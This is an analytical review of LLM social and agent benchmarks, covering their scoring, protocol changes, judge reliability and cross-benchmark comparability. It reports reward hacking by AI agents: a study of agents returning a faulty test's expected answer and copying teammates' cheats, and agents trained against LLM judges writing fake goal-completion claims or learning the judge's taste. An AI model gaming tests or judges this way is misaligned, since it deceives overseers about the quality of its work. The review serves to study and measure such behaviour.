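The software gives the werewolves points, such as two for getting one of their own elected sheriff and one when the players vote out a villager. But GPT-4o plays the werewolves, and their points count only towards a separate net score, the villagers' points minus the werewolves'. A second set of games with the sides swapped would show how well the model being tested plays the werewolves.

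In MultiAgentBench's Werewolf game, villagers earn points for voting out a werewolf, so detecting deception counts as a scored ability. But the seer can learn a player's role directly, so a correct vote may only show that the others trusted the seer. The net score also includes 0.2 points for each villager's vote against a werewolf and −0.1 for each vote against a fellow villager. Publishing those votes separately would measure detection better.

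Villagers also have to persuade one another, but they are copies of the same model, and the result doesn't show who changed whose mind. Memory matters because a game lasts several days, yet no score measures it separately and nothing carries over to the next game. In bargaining, the judge rates whether the agents dealt with each other constructively, but not whether they would want to trade again.

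### Inferring what the other side knows

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, measured how much hidden information matters by removing it. They ran GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B on Sotopia's scenarios in three ways, with 450 conversations for each model and setting:

- **Agents:** two copies of the model talk, and neither sees the other's goal. This is Sotopia's usual setup.
- **Mindreaders:** two copies talk, but each also sees the other's goal and secrets.
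- **Script:** one copy sees everything and writes both sides of the conversation at once.

GPT-4 judged how well the characters achieved their goals. Both models scored significantly higher as Mindreaders or in Script mode than as Agents. When two characters had to find a mutual friend, Mindreaders did about as well as Script, which suggests that missing information caused most of the difference. When they haggled over classified ads, Mindreaders did significantly worse than Script, so knowing the other side's target price was not enough to match Script's results.

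The Script conversations about sales always ended in a deal, while separate agents tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely. One model writes both sides of a script and can make the buyer or seller give in, so its high score is weak evidence of how well it negotiates. Human raters also found the scripts more natural. In one road-trip script, the passenger notices at once when the tired driver yawns, whereas separate agents tend to explain their feelings at length.

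Zhou, Su and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations. This helped only a little when the model had to play one character with limited information, perhaps because the characters in a script never have to find anything out. The results also suggest that Sotopia could score inference by running each cooperative task with and without the hidden information and reporting the difference. A smaller gap would mean the model is better at finding out what it needs.

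AgentSense tests inference directly by asking the agents questions after the conversation. Mou and colleagues built 245 scenario templates from film and television scripts and gave each five different casts, making 1,225 scenarios. A scenario can have more than two characters, and a character can have several goals. In 363 scenarios, at least one character also has private information, and the other characters answer multiple-choice questions about it, each with one correct answer out of four.

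The questions were fairly easy to guess. In a separate test, models answered 100 of them from the background alone, without the conversation. The table compares those results with the results after the conversation. Goal completion is the share of goals that a majority of three LLM judges considered achieved.

| Model playing all characters | Goal completion | Correct after the conversation | Correct before it | Difference |
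|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 76.9% | 62% | +15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 68.4% | 51% | +17 |
| Llama-3-8b | 80.7% | 69.7% | 54% | +16 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 77.4% | 74.8% | 55% | +20 |
| Llama-2-7b | 55.8% | 33.1% | 35% | −2 |

Guessing would give 25%, so GPT-4o could get more than two-thirds of its lead over chance in the blind test, without the conversation. The difference between a model's scores with and without the conversation better measures what it learns from the conversation, and by this standard GPT-4o is no better than much smaller models. The comparison is rough because the blind test used only a sample of the questions.

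This also affects AgentSense's measure of secret-keeping, which is the share of questions that the other characters get wrong. A character who never spoke would score only about 38% against GPT-4o. Even so, the method distinguishes models better than Sotopia's does, because somebody is always trying to learn the secret.

The number of participants made little or no difference to how often characters achieved their goals. Changing the cast made a statistically significant difference in only 7.4% of the templates, when about 5% would be expected by chance at the 5% level. Sotopia's five pairs of characters per scenario may therefore add less variety than five new scenarios would.

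### Spotting a liar without hearing one

*SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether players can detect deception without conversation. In its game, which resembles Among Us, five crew members try to finish their tasks while two hidden impostors sabotage the work and kill crew members. All players vote on whom to remove without discussion, so they have to judge from actions alone and a persuasive talker has no advantage.

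At the first vote, a crew member choosing at random among the other six players would pick an impostor 33% of the time. The six open models (14 to 120 billion parameters) averaged 29.9%. A navigation aid suggested the best moves, so getting lost is unlikely to explain the result. Larger models weren't consistently better. Impostors won about 93% of games, but this is weak evidence that the models are good at deceiving, since the crews often ran out of time to finish their tasks.

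Speeches and the seer help MultiAgentBench's villagers, so a team could do well there and still be poor at spotting suspicious behavior. SocialGrid's league included no frontier models, and GPT-5-mini's strong results as a villager in SocialGym suggest that newer models can do much better when players talk.

### Remembering earlier conversations

In Sotopia, two friends who meet in one task don't remember it in another. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) linked 40 episodes between the same two characters and gave the agents a record of what had happened. For example, a character who had already donated to one charity might be harder to persuade the next time. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1.

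The agents first received the full transcripts of all earlier episodes. Their scores for believability and goal completion fell as the transcripts accumulated, and GPT-4o's fell the most. Some agents confused themselves with the other character or pursued a goal from an earlier episode. Goel and Zhu then replaced each transcript with a summary of 200 to 300 words on what happened, which negotiating techniques worked and what the agent had learned about the other character. With these summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 kept nearly perfect scores throughout.

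This first test gives little evidence about whether the agents can use their memories. An agent could do almost perfectly by treating each episode as new, so the decline with full transcripts mainly shows that the extra text distracted the models. Goel and Zhu recognized this and wrote five harder scenarios that require something from earlier episodes, such as a fact about the other character or a negotiating technique. All the models' goal scores dropped sharply on these, even with the summaries, while people playing the same tasks kept their high scores. This part of the study does test memory, but five scenarios are a small sample.

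Goel and Zhu's believability scores are harsher than Sotopia's. They found that GPT-4 was too generous as a judge when the record was long, so they added eight checks and took off five points for each failure. A character that starts at 9 drops to 4 after one failure and to 0 after two. One check is whether a character states its private goal outright. A human annotator reviewed 50 episodes that GPT-4 had passed on this check and thought 17 should have failed. This fits other evidence that LLM judges miss such leaks.

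### Unable or unwilling

A low score on a social task may mean that a model lacks the skill or that it prefers not to use it. SocialEval's branching stories give some evidence on which is the case. Chen and colleagues had screenwriters create the 153 stories and sorted them into seven kinds of situation, including cooperation, negotiation, competition and conflict. The accompanying 2,493 questions cover 32 social skills. A story has about nine possible paths on average, and only one or two of them reach the goal.

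The 19 models tended to choose kind and cooperative lines even when these led to failure. GPT-4 did something similar in Sotopia when it compromised over the music. A model that never bluffs might be bad at bluffing or might prefer to be honest, and a goal score can't distinguish between the two. Researchers could ask the model which line is most likely to succeed and then compare its answer with the line it chose.

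Part of the pattern may arise because competitive stories are harder. Graduate students also did worse in them, reaching the goal 55% of the time in Chinese and 40% in English, compared with 65% and 60% in stories where helping others matters. Only 20 of the 153 stories involve harming someone else's interests, so SocialEval provides less evidence about deception than about cooperation.

### Larger groups with different abilities

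In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game in September 2026. People wrote 100 tasks, and a language model generated another 100 variants. In one task, miners collect ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge weapons. Each agent has its own skills and starting place, sees only its own surroundings, and can coordinate only by sending messages. A task lasts 25 to 55 rounds, and a program checks the result.

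AgentWorld also measures what share of the agents' actions contributed to success. A language model works backwards from the final action, deciding which earlier actions made it possible. If 12 of a team's 27 actions contributed, the score is 12 ÷ 27 = 0.44. A failed task scores 0. The table gives the results on the 100 original tasks. DeepSeek's share for solved tasks is calculated from its other two results.

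| Model | Tasks solved | Contribution score, all tasks | Share of actions that contributed, solved tasks only | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 61% | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 65% | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 57% | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | 63% | 7.5 |

Gemini's score of 0.320 across all tasks is low mainly because failed tasks count as zero, though Shu and colleagues take it to mean that less than a third of its actions were useful. When the teams succeeded, 57% to 65% of their actions contributed, and DeepSeek's teams were about as efficient as Gemini's. The score for all tasks therefore mostly reflects the success rate. The share for solved tasks is a better measure of teamwork, though a team that solves only easy tasks may look efficient.

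AgentWorld includes a single-agent baseline, which most of MultiAgentBench lacks. One Gemini agent with all the roles and items solved 28.6% of the tasks, compared with 52% for the team. The two figures probably cover different tasks, since 28.6% can't come from 100 tasks but does fit 10 out of 35. On a 35-task subset that the study used elsewhere, the team solved 54.3%, or 19 tasks. The team's lead is still large, but every agent gets one action per round and the single agent played about as many rounds as the team, so a team of ten would have had about ten times as many actions.

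The version without messages gives better evidence that communication matters, because the team stays the same size. Without messages, teams solved 22.9% of the tasks (consistent with 8 out of 35), slightly below the single agent's result. A plan written by people didn't make up for the missing messages. When one agent read every message and coordinated the team, the rate rose to 60%, only about two tasks more than the normal team solved.

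### Picking up bad habits from a group

Working in a group can also change how an agent behaves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a particular test. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the problem, or it could cheat by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

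In some versions, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing whether the system had accepted or rejected it. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives that model's results in several experiments.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
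| A teammate's cheat, labeled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, rejected by an AI reviewer in nearly every case | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20% |

Some of this effect comes from learning how the grading works rather than from following teammates. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that saw an empty record without that sentence. A teammate's cheat also shows the agent how to cheat. But the label mattered even when the code was identical, and copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

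Cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the code of six neighbors, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

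The effect depends on the model. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's rate of cheating rose from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid used only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often this copying happens in real teams.

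None of the three benchmarks would show whether a teammate's rule-breaking leads an agent to break rules too. AgentBench tests agents alone, and Sotopia's characters have no wider group to copy. MultiAgentBench's programmers can learn from one another's work, but its scores rate the finished program and the quality of communication and planning, so a team that agreed on a forbidden shortcut could look well coordinated. To measure the influence, a benchmark would need to run the same agent alone and alongside a teammate who breaks a rule, and publish how often the agent breaks it in each case.

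## Change over time: newer models, altered protocols and training on the score

In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 7.62 out of 10 for goal completion in Sotopia. Two years later, a trained version of Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters scored 9.08. Some of that rise probably reflects better social skills, but scores from different years can also mean different things. When models get close to the top of the scale, their scores no longer distinguish them (a ceiling effect). Researchers may also change the protocol, meaning the tasks, partner, judge and settings used to produce the score. Developers may train a model on the score itself, so that it learns whatever earns a high rating.

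### Where the Sotopia scores stand

The table gives goal completion scores with GPT-4o as both partner and judge. Most of the scores come from *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, which introduced the training method AMPO. Yu and colleagues reported the score for their method, Sotopia-RL. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* added the method LHRL-VGR in August 2026.

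| Model | Training on Sotopia-style ratings | Goal, all tasks | Goal, Sotopia-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | LHRL-VGR | 8.78 | 7.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AMPO | 8.75 | 7.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AMPO | 8.60 | 7.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 8.42 | 6.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sotopia-RL | 8.31 | 7.17 |
| GPT-4o | None | 8.19 | 6.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 8.14 | 6.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 8.12 | 6.70 |
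| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 7.92 | 6.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 6.71 | 5.90 |

The scores for GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 are identical to the second decimal in all three papers. The papers probably share one set of runs, so their agreement doesn't confirm the numbers. The newest general-purpose model in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is from 2025. Researchers rated newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna on Sotopia's dimensions in October 2026, so the table doesn't show what the best current models can do.

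Eight of the general-purpose models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, scored between 7.80 and 8.42 on the full set. This narrow range could be a ceiling effect, since the two characters can't both succeed in some scenarios, such as the sale of the antique chair, which keeps the highest achievable average below 10.

Some models also did worse because of real mistakes. The AMPO paper analyzes the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. When QwQ-32B played the buyer of the Samsung phone, its reasoning raised the option of buying two and then failed to settle whether the $454 target was for one phone or both.

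The ceiling is clearer for believability. Yu and colleagues tested ten differently trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on Sotopia-hard, and all ten scored between 8.81 and 9.01, apparently because the judge gives nearly every model about a 9.

### How Sotopia's protocol changed

The table shows the protocols that five studies ran under the name Sotopia. In the later studies, "cloned" means a copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to imitate GPT-4o's conversations.

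| Study | Partner | Judge | Full set | Sotopia-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia (2023) | Four models in turn; people on the hard tasks | GPT-4 | 450 tasks | 20 tasks |
| Sotopia-π (2024) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 90 scenarios | 14 scenarios |
| Sotopia-RL (2025) | GPT-4o or the cloned model | GPT-4o | 90 scenarios, 2 pairs of characters each | 14 scenarios, 10 pairs each |
| AMPO (2025) | The same model or GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 450 tasks | 70 tasks |
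| LHRL-VGR (2026) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 450 tasks | 70 tasks |

The change in the hard set from 20 tasks to 14 scenarios may be smaller than it looks. If the original 20 tasks came from 14 scenarios, later researchers may have kept those scenarios and used all five pairs of characters for each, which gives 70 tasks. The original difficulty rule would not have selected 50 of those tasks, so the new set would probably be easier on average. This is another reason not to compare the later scores with GPT-4's 4.85 from 2023.

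Zhou and colleagues scored financial and material benefits from −5 to 5, which gives an overall range of −30/7 to 40/7. The AMPO and LHRL-VGR papers describe the financial scale as running from 0 to 10, which gives −25/7 to 45/7. But the judge's instructions reprinted in the AMPO paper still use −5 to 5, as did Yu and colleagues' human raters. The description therefore seems to have changed while the scoring stayed the same, and the published averages need no correction. The error matters only when converting scores to percentages. GPT-4o's overall score of 3.76 is 80% of the way up the correct range but 73% of the way up the wrong one.

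Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4o as the judge probably matters more. Yu and colleagues had both models score their agents on Sotopia-hard. Both gave the cloned model 6.76, but GPT-4 gave the Sotopia-RL agent 8.25 and GPT-4o gave it 7.81. The difference between the two judges' scores therefore depends on the agent.

Untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than Llama-3.1-8B when each model talked to itself (7.91 against 6.99), but lower when each talked to GPT-4o (6.71 against 7.68).

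The choice of partner also affects AMPO's main claim, a 15.6% improvement over GPT-4o on the hard tasks. That figure compares two self-play scores, 8.06 for the trained Llama and 6.97 for GPT-4o. When both models talk to GPT-4o, the scores are 7.68 and 6.97, an improvement of 10.2%.

### Four ways of training on the score

In all four training methods, a language model rates conversations much as Sotopia's judge does, and the agent learns from the ratings. The training scenarios are separate from the test scenarios, so the agents can't memorize the test, but they can still learn what language models rate highly in a conversation.

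*SOTOPIA-π* trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on new social tasks invented by GPT-4. Mistral learned first from conversations in which GPT-4 played both characters, then from its own conversations. Both steps used only conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly for goal completion. Mistral's goal score rose from 5.07 to 7.62 on the full set, apparently matching GPT-4's.

This match is weaker than it looks. GPT-4's scores in that comparison, 7.62 for goals and 3.31 overall, are exactly its averages from the 2023 study, so the researchers probably reused them. If so, GPT-4's scores include conversations with two weak partners, while Mistral always talked to GPT-3.5.

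In Sotopia-RL, GPT-4o rates each remark's contribution from 0 to 1 after reading the whole conversation. The reward for a remark is

reward = final score × contribution

Yu and colleagues calculate a reward for each remark by multiplying the conversation's score by the remark's contribution to it. If the conversation scored 8 for goal completion and a remark's contribution was 0.5, the remark gets a reward of 4. They calculate these rewards for goals, relationships and knowledge, put them on a common scale and average them. They then train a second model to predict the averaged reward from the conversation so far, and use it to guide the agent's training.

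When GPT-4o rated each remark after seeing the full conversation, the trained agent scored 7.81 on the hard tasks, compared with 6.76 for the cloned model it started from. The agent did no better than the cloned model, scoring 6.69, when GPT-4o rated each remark without seeing how the conversation ended.

AMPO trains an agent to decide how much to think before it speaks. The agent chooses among four modes, from an immediate reply to simulating the effects of several strategies. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, rates goal completion before and after each reply, and the reward depends on how much of the remaining distance the reply covered. If the rating rises from 6 to 8, the reply covered 2 of the 4 remaining points, or 0.5. AMPO converts this to a reward between 0 and 1:

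(0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75

AMPO then reduces the reward if the reply is too long. It compares the average reward of each mode as well as the rewards of individual replies, and prefers the shorter mode when all the replies earn the same reward. Llama trained with AMPO used 581 tokens per turn, compared with 865 when trained with a standard method that ignores the modes. Its goal score in self-play was also higher, at 9.08 compared with 8.86.

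LHRL-VGR has the agent write a short strategy before each reply, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge during training. The agent drafts eight replies. If their goal ratings differ enough, it earns its reward for progress towards the goal. Otherwise, it earns the reward for following its strategy.

This rule exists because the judge's ratings are noisy. The researchers made eight versions of each of 50 conversations, changing only a space, a punctuation mark or a single word. The variance of the ratings reached 0.6, a standard deviation of almost 0.8 points between versions with the same meaning. The threshold that worked best was a variance of 0.3, so some of the differences that the method rewards as progress are probably noise.

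### Did people see the same improvement?

GPT-4 was the judge for the first two rows below and GPT-4o for the other three. In two of the studies, people also scored the agents' goal completion on the hard tasks.

| Agent | Rated by the judge | Rated by people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | +0.64 |
| Mistral-7B, Sotopia-π | 5.71 | 4.29 | +1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Sotopia-π's method | 6.84 | 5.41 | +1.43 |
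| Qwen2.5-7B, rewarded for goals only | 7.21 | 5.80 | +1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Sotopia-RL | 7.81 | 5.89 | +1.92 |

GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the trained Mistral almost level with GPT-4 itself, while people rated it about a point lower. *SOTOPIA-π* reports that the gap between GPT-4's ratings and people's widened as training raised the scores GPT-4 gave, and calls for better judges. People did find the trained Mistral clearly better than the untrained one, including gains of about 2 points each in believability and relationships. The size of its gap to GPT-4 is less certain, because people gave the trained Mistral 5.25, the same score they gave GPT-4 in 2023 when it talked with human partners on the original 20 tasks.

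In the Sotopia-RL study, people ranked the three agents in the same order as the judge but saw smaller differences. The judge scored Sotopia-RL 0.97 higher than Sotopia-π's method, while people scored it 0.48 higher. Adding rewards for relationships and knowledge to the goal reward raised the judge's score by 0.60 and people's by 0.09. People rated just 28 conversations per method, so the 0.09 gain could easily be due to chance. Yu and colleagues point out that the judge's scores correlated most strongly with people's for their own agent, at 0.87, but a high correlation doesn't rule out inflated scores.

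The human evidence for the other two methods is people's preferences. Three annotators compared pairs of conversations without knowing which model had produced them, and AMPO beat three other training methods on goals, relationships and financial benefits. Pairs of annotators agreed 73% of the time. For LHRL-VGR, three linguistics graduate students chose the best strategies and replies in 50 situations, but only from differently trained versions of the same system, so their choices can't confirm its lead over GPT-4o or AMPO.

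### Learning the judge's taste

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing better at what the score is supposed to measure. During the experiments for AMPO, some agents did this crudely, by writing "##100% GOAL completion##" or announcing an agreement before any discussion. Annotators checked AMPO's conversations for these patterns and found none. That rules out obvious cheating, but the check would miss an agent that had learned a style the judge overrates.

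Yu and colleagues respond to this worry by changing the judge and the partner. Their agent beat the cloned model under all five judges they tried, by 0.86 to 1.49 points. AMPO also kept its lead over the standard training method when Claude Sonnet 4 or Llama-3.1-70B replaced GPT-4o as the judge. These checks rule out the possibility that the gains depend on a quirk of one model, but different judges may favor the same things. Yu and colleagues found that different language models' ratings of individual remarks correlate at more than 0.7. They count this in favor of their rewards, but it also means that a second language model isn't an independent check on the first.

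The results with different partners are mixed, although the paper concludes that they show no reward hacking. The trained agent beat the cloned model by 1.48 points when the partner was GPT-4o, but by only 0.17 when it was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With Claude, its overall score was slightly lower than the cloned model's (3.24 against 3.35).

The agent's remarks also grew longer, averaging 77 words, compared with 37 for the cloned model and 17 for the people in the 2023 study. This suggests that the agent learned a habit people might not want. Yu and colleagues read the longer remarks as a sign of richer conversation, but AMPO's developers saw similar growth in their early experiments, decided that it brought no strategic benefit, and added the penalty for length.

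The agent also became worse at keeping secrets. On the full set, its average score for secrets fell from −0.09 to −0.61, equivalent to giving away a critical secret in about 6 of 100 performances instead of 1. When the researchers doubled the weight of the goal reward, the secrets score fell to −1.31. The overall score still rose from 3.55 to 3.94, because the gains in relationships, knowledge and goals were larger than the drop in the secrets score.

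The best evidence of real skill comes from *NegotiationArena*, a set of bargaining games scored by profit and not used in training. AMPO's developers tested their agents there against GPT-4o. In the buying and selling game, training raised Qwen's win rate from 38% to 55% and Llama's from 9% to 50%. Agents can't win these games by flattering a judge, so the training must have taught them something about bargaining. But the standard training method achieved nearly as much, with win rates of 53% and 49%, so the test provides little evidence that AMPO's modes in particular helped.

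### AgentBench and MultiAgentBench

The latest overall scores in the AgentBench paper are for models from 2024, the best of which reached less than a third of the maximum. These scores show no ceiling effect, but they can't show how close models from 2025 and 2026 are to the maximum. Anyone reporting a newer score would also need to name the benchmark release, because task settings differ between releases.

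Unlike a model trained on Sotopia, a model trained on AgentBench would have little opportunity to learn a judge's preferences, because programs check most of the results. But it could gain many points just by practicing the required format.

MultiAgentBench's database scenario may already be close to its ceiling, since the newer models in *UniACE* scored up to 99.3. But those models also had ready-made diagnostic tools. Running one of the original models with the same tools would show how much of the rise in scores comes from the change of protocol.

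The coordination score would be riskier to train on, because a language model assigns it based largely on what the agents write. Agents can probably learn to write clear messages and sensible plans more easily than they can learn to do the work.

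## Comparability: what happens when results are set side by side

Suppose two agents settle politely on $85 for the antique chair, when the buyer had hoped for $80 and the seller for $90. The buyer got halfway to its goal, so Sotopia's judge might give it 5 for goal completion. If it also gets 9 for believability, 3 for knowledge, 1 each for relationship and money, and zeros for secrets and social rules, its overall score is the average, 19 ÷ 7 = 2.71.

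MultiAgentBench's judge rates strategy, progress and interaction from 1 to 5. A friendly, balanced deal could easily get 4, 5 and 4, for a task score of 86.7 out of 100. AgentBench's shopping tasks involve no bargaining, so it has no task for this conversation and its score is missing rather than zero.

Now suppose the buyer haggles bluntly and gets the chair for $80. The ratings below are invented, but they follow each benchmark's scoring instructions.

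| Score for the buyer | Polite deal at $85 | Blunt deal at $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia, goal completion (0 to 10) | 5 | 10 |
| Sotopia, overall score (−4.29 to 5.71) | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| MultiAgentBench, bargaining (20 to 100) | 86.7 | 66.7 |
| AgentBench | No task | No task |

The blunt buyer did better by Sotopia's standard and worse by MultiAgentBench's. The polite deal's two scores, 5 out of 10 on Sotopia and 87 out of 100 on MultiAgentBench, describe the same conversation, but someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the agent is better at MultiAgentBench's kind of bargaining.

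That conclusion relies on a common inference that if a model scores higher on one benchmark than on another, it is better at the first benchmark's kind of task. The inference works only if the same model earned both scores, a point means the same on both scales, the model worked under the same conditions, and the tasks require the ability they are named after. In the chair example, the model and the conversation are identical, but the conclusion fails because the scales reward different things. With the published results, the other assumptions are in doubt too.

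### One name, three models

GPT-3.5 is the only model name that appears in all three original studies, and each study used a different version. The percentages in the last column show how far up the possible range each score lies.

| Benchmark | Version | Score | Possible range | Position in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 2.32 | 0 to 10.08 | 23% |
| Sotopia | gpt-3.5-turbo-16k-0613 | 2.93 | −4.29 to 5.71 | 72% |
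| MultiAgentBench | gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 43.9 | 10 to 100 | 38% |

Sotopia, AgentBench and MultiAgentBench used different versions of the same OpenAI model. The versions in Sotopia and AgentBench date from June 2023, and Sotopia's accepts longer prompts. MultiAgentBench used a version released in January 2024, so any difference between its results and the others could come from OpenAI's changes to the model.

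Even with a single version, the percentages would misleadingly make GPT-3.5 look much better at conversation than at practical tasks. An agent that scored zero on every measure would be at 0% on AgentBench but 43% of the way up Sotopia's range, because two of Sotopia's seven scales start at −5 and two at −10.

Open models are easier to match across studies because their weights are fixed, but companies can run them differently. Zhu and colleagues used "Turbo" versions of two Llama models through the hosting company Together AI, so a researcher who runs the original weights may get somewhat different results.

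### The same order on two benchmarks

AgentBench and Sotopia both test the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, Llama-2-70b-chat and, if its two June versions count as one model, GPT-3.5. They rank these three models in the same order.

| Model | AgentBench, overall | Sotopia, overall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.01 | 3.31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.32 | 2.93 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 0.78 | 2.52 |

Three models can be ranked in six ways, so two unrelated benchmarks would rank them in the same order by chance one time in six. Four shared models in the same order would be stronger evidence, since that happens by chance only one time in 24. The agreement also doesn't show that the benchmarks measure the same ability. GPT-4 was the most capable model of its time on many kinds of test, so it would probably have come first even on two tests with little in common.

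The sizes of the gaps can't be compared. GPT-4 scores about five times as high as Llama on AgentBench and 1.3 times as high on Sotopia, but the Sotopia ratio depends on where its scales put zero. If the overall score ran from 0 to 10 instead, GPT-4 would score 7.60 and Llama 6.81 for the same conversations, a ratio of 1.1.

One comparison doesn't depend on the units or the zero point, which is how far GPT-3.5 lies along the way from Llama to GPT-4:

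(GPT-3.5 − Llama) ÷ (GPT-4 − Llama)

This gives 48% for AgentBench and 52% for Sotopia, but the similarity is probably a coincidence. GPT-3.5 is only 18% of the way to GPT-4 on AgentBench's household tasks and 125% of the way on its database tasks, where it beat GPT-4. On Sotopia's goal completion, the figure is 48% when GPT-4 is the judge and 30% when people are.

The two studies also explain Llama's weak results differently. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it had less training on human feedback. Liu and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did about as well as the 13-billion one. They attribute this to insufficient pre-training, since both versions were trained on the same amount of text and a larger model needs more. Neither study tests its explanation, but both could be right, in which case Llama came last on the two benchmarks for different reasons.

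### How the average decides the ranking

The scale matters even within one benchmark, because an overall score has to combine tasks with very different typical scores. MultiAgentBench's overall score depends heavily on how its six task scores are combined. A plain average counts a point equally in every scenario, while AgentBench's method first divides each score by the scenario's average.

A third method subtracts what a team can get without doing anything useful. This floor is 20 in research, coding and bargaining, 40 in the database scenario, and zero in Minecraft and Werewolf:

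adjusted score = (score − floor) ÷ (100 − floor) × 100

| Model | Plain average | AgentBench's method | Average above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 52.7 | 1.35 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.0 | 0.89 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.3 | 1.06 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4 | 0.84 | 33.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.9 | 0.86 | 33.5 |

GPT-4o mini ranks first with every method. Llama-3.1-70B ranks ahead of Llama-3.3-70B by plain average but behind it by AgentBench's method. AgentBench's method also reverses the order of the last two models, which tie when the floor is subtracted.

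The two larger Llama models are hard to rank because each beat the other in three of the six scenarios. Llama-3.1-70B did better in the research, coding and database scenarios, and Llama-3.3-70B in Minecraft, bargaining and Werewolf. How much each win counts depends on how the scores are averaged. In a plain average, the largest single difference is Llama-3.1-70B's 24.5-point lead in the database scenario. AgentBench's method gives more weight to Minecraft and Werewolf, where typical scores are low, so one point in Minecraft counts about seven times as much as one point in research.

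Neither averaging method is clearly right. However, the database scenario is a poor basis for a ranking because the models scored close to chance on it. Without it, Llama-3.3-70B leads under both methods, by 51.0 to 47.0 with the plain average and by 1.13 to 0.81 with AgentBench's method.

How scores are combined also affects the ranking in AgentBench. Llama-2-70b is just ahead of Llama-2-13b on the overall score, 0.78 to 0.77. A plain average of the eight environments would put the smaller model ahead, 11.3 to 9.8, mainly because it did much better in web shopping.

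### Different test conditions

Two scores can also differ because the models worked under different rules. The table compares the agent settings in the three original studies.

| Condition | AgentBench | Sotopia | MultiAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | The prompt asks for a thought before each action | No request to reason first | Separate modules for reasoning, planning and memory |
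| Length limit | Differs by environment; 8 rounds in the Linux tasks | 20 turns | 5 rounds in research, 20 in Minecraft |
| What the model sees of the past | Instructions and the latest turns, up to about 3,500 tokens | The conversation so far | Recent events and relevant entries from memory |
| Other party | None, a script or a helpful host | Four models in turn | Copies of the model; GPT-4o as the werewolves |

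These settings can favor one model over another. AgentBench asks models to think before they answer, which helps those that reason well when prompted this way. Sotopia does not, and Zhou and colleagues left such prompting methods for future work. AgentBench also removes old turns, which gives some help to models that tend to lose track of long conversations. It uses a temperature of 0, so a model gives its most likely response each time, while at 1 it also gives less likely ones. A model whose most likely response is good but whose others are often bad may therefore do better in AgentBench.

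El Filali and Bedar argue that prompt formats, inference settings (such as temperature) and the execution context are part of what an agent evaluation measures. They point out that even mismatched speaker labels can cause a model to fail dramatically, so a model may score low because the prompt didn't suit it.

AgentBench handles some comparability problems well. Different models split text into tokens differently, so Liu and colleagues measure length with their own rule, which counts one token for every six letters of a word, rounding up. AgentBench therefore cuts the record of an episode at the same point for every model. But some older models had no chat format and could only continue a text. AgentBench added speaker labels to the record for these models, so not all models got exactly the same prompt.

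Comparisons within one benchmark are still much safer than comparisons between benchmarks, because most conditions are the same for every model. Nearly all of those conditions differ between AgentBench and Sotopia. If a model does well on one and badly on the other, no calculation can separate the effects of the temperature, the prompt and the other party.

### What 20 card games can show

A difference can also be luck. AgentBench plays only 20 card games with each model. If a model wins half of them, the standard error of its win rate is:

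√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from about 28% to 72%, which covers both a poor player and a good one.

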